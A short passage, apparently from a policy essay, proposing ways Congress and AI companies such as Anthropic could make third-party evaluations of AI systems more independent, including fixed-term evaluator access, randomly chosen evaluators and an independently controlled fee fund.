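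Congress could fill several of these gaps by giving evaluators a right of access and a regulator the power to act on what they find. The companies could fill others without waiting for legislation. Anthropic could promise METR access for a fixed term, so that a harsh report early on would not put the rest of its access at risk. It could let a regulator or a university choose its next evaluator at random from a list of qualified ones. It could also pay Accenture's fee into a fund that someone else controls, which is roughly the arrangement it says it would prefer.
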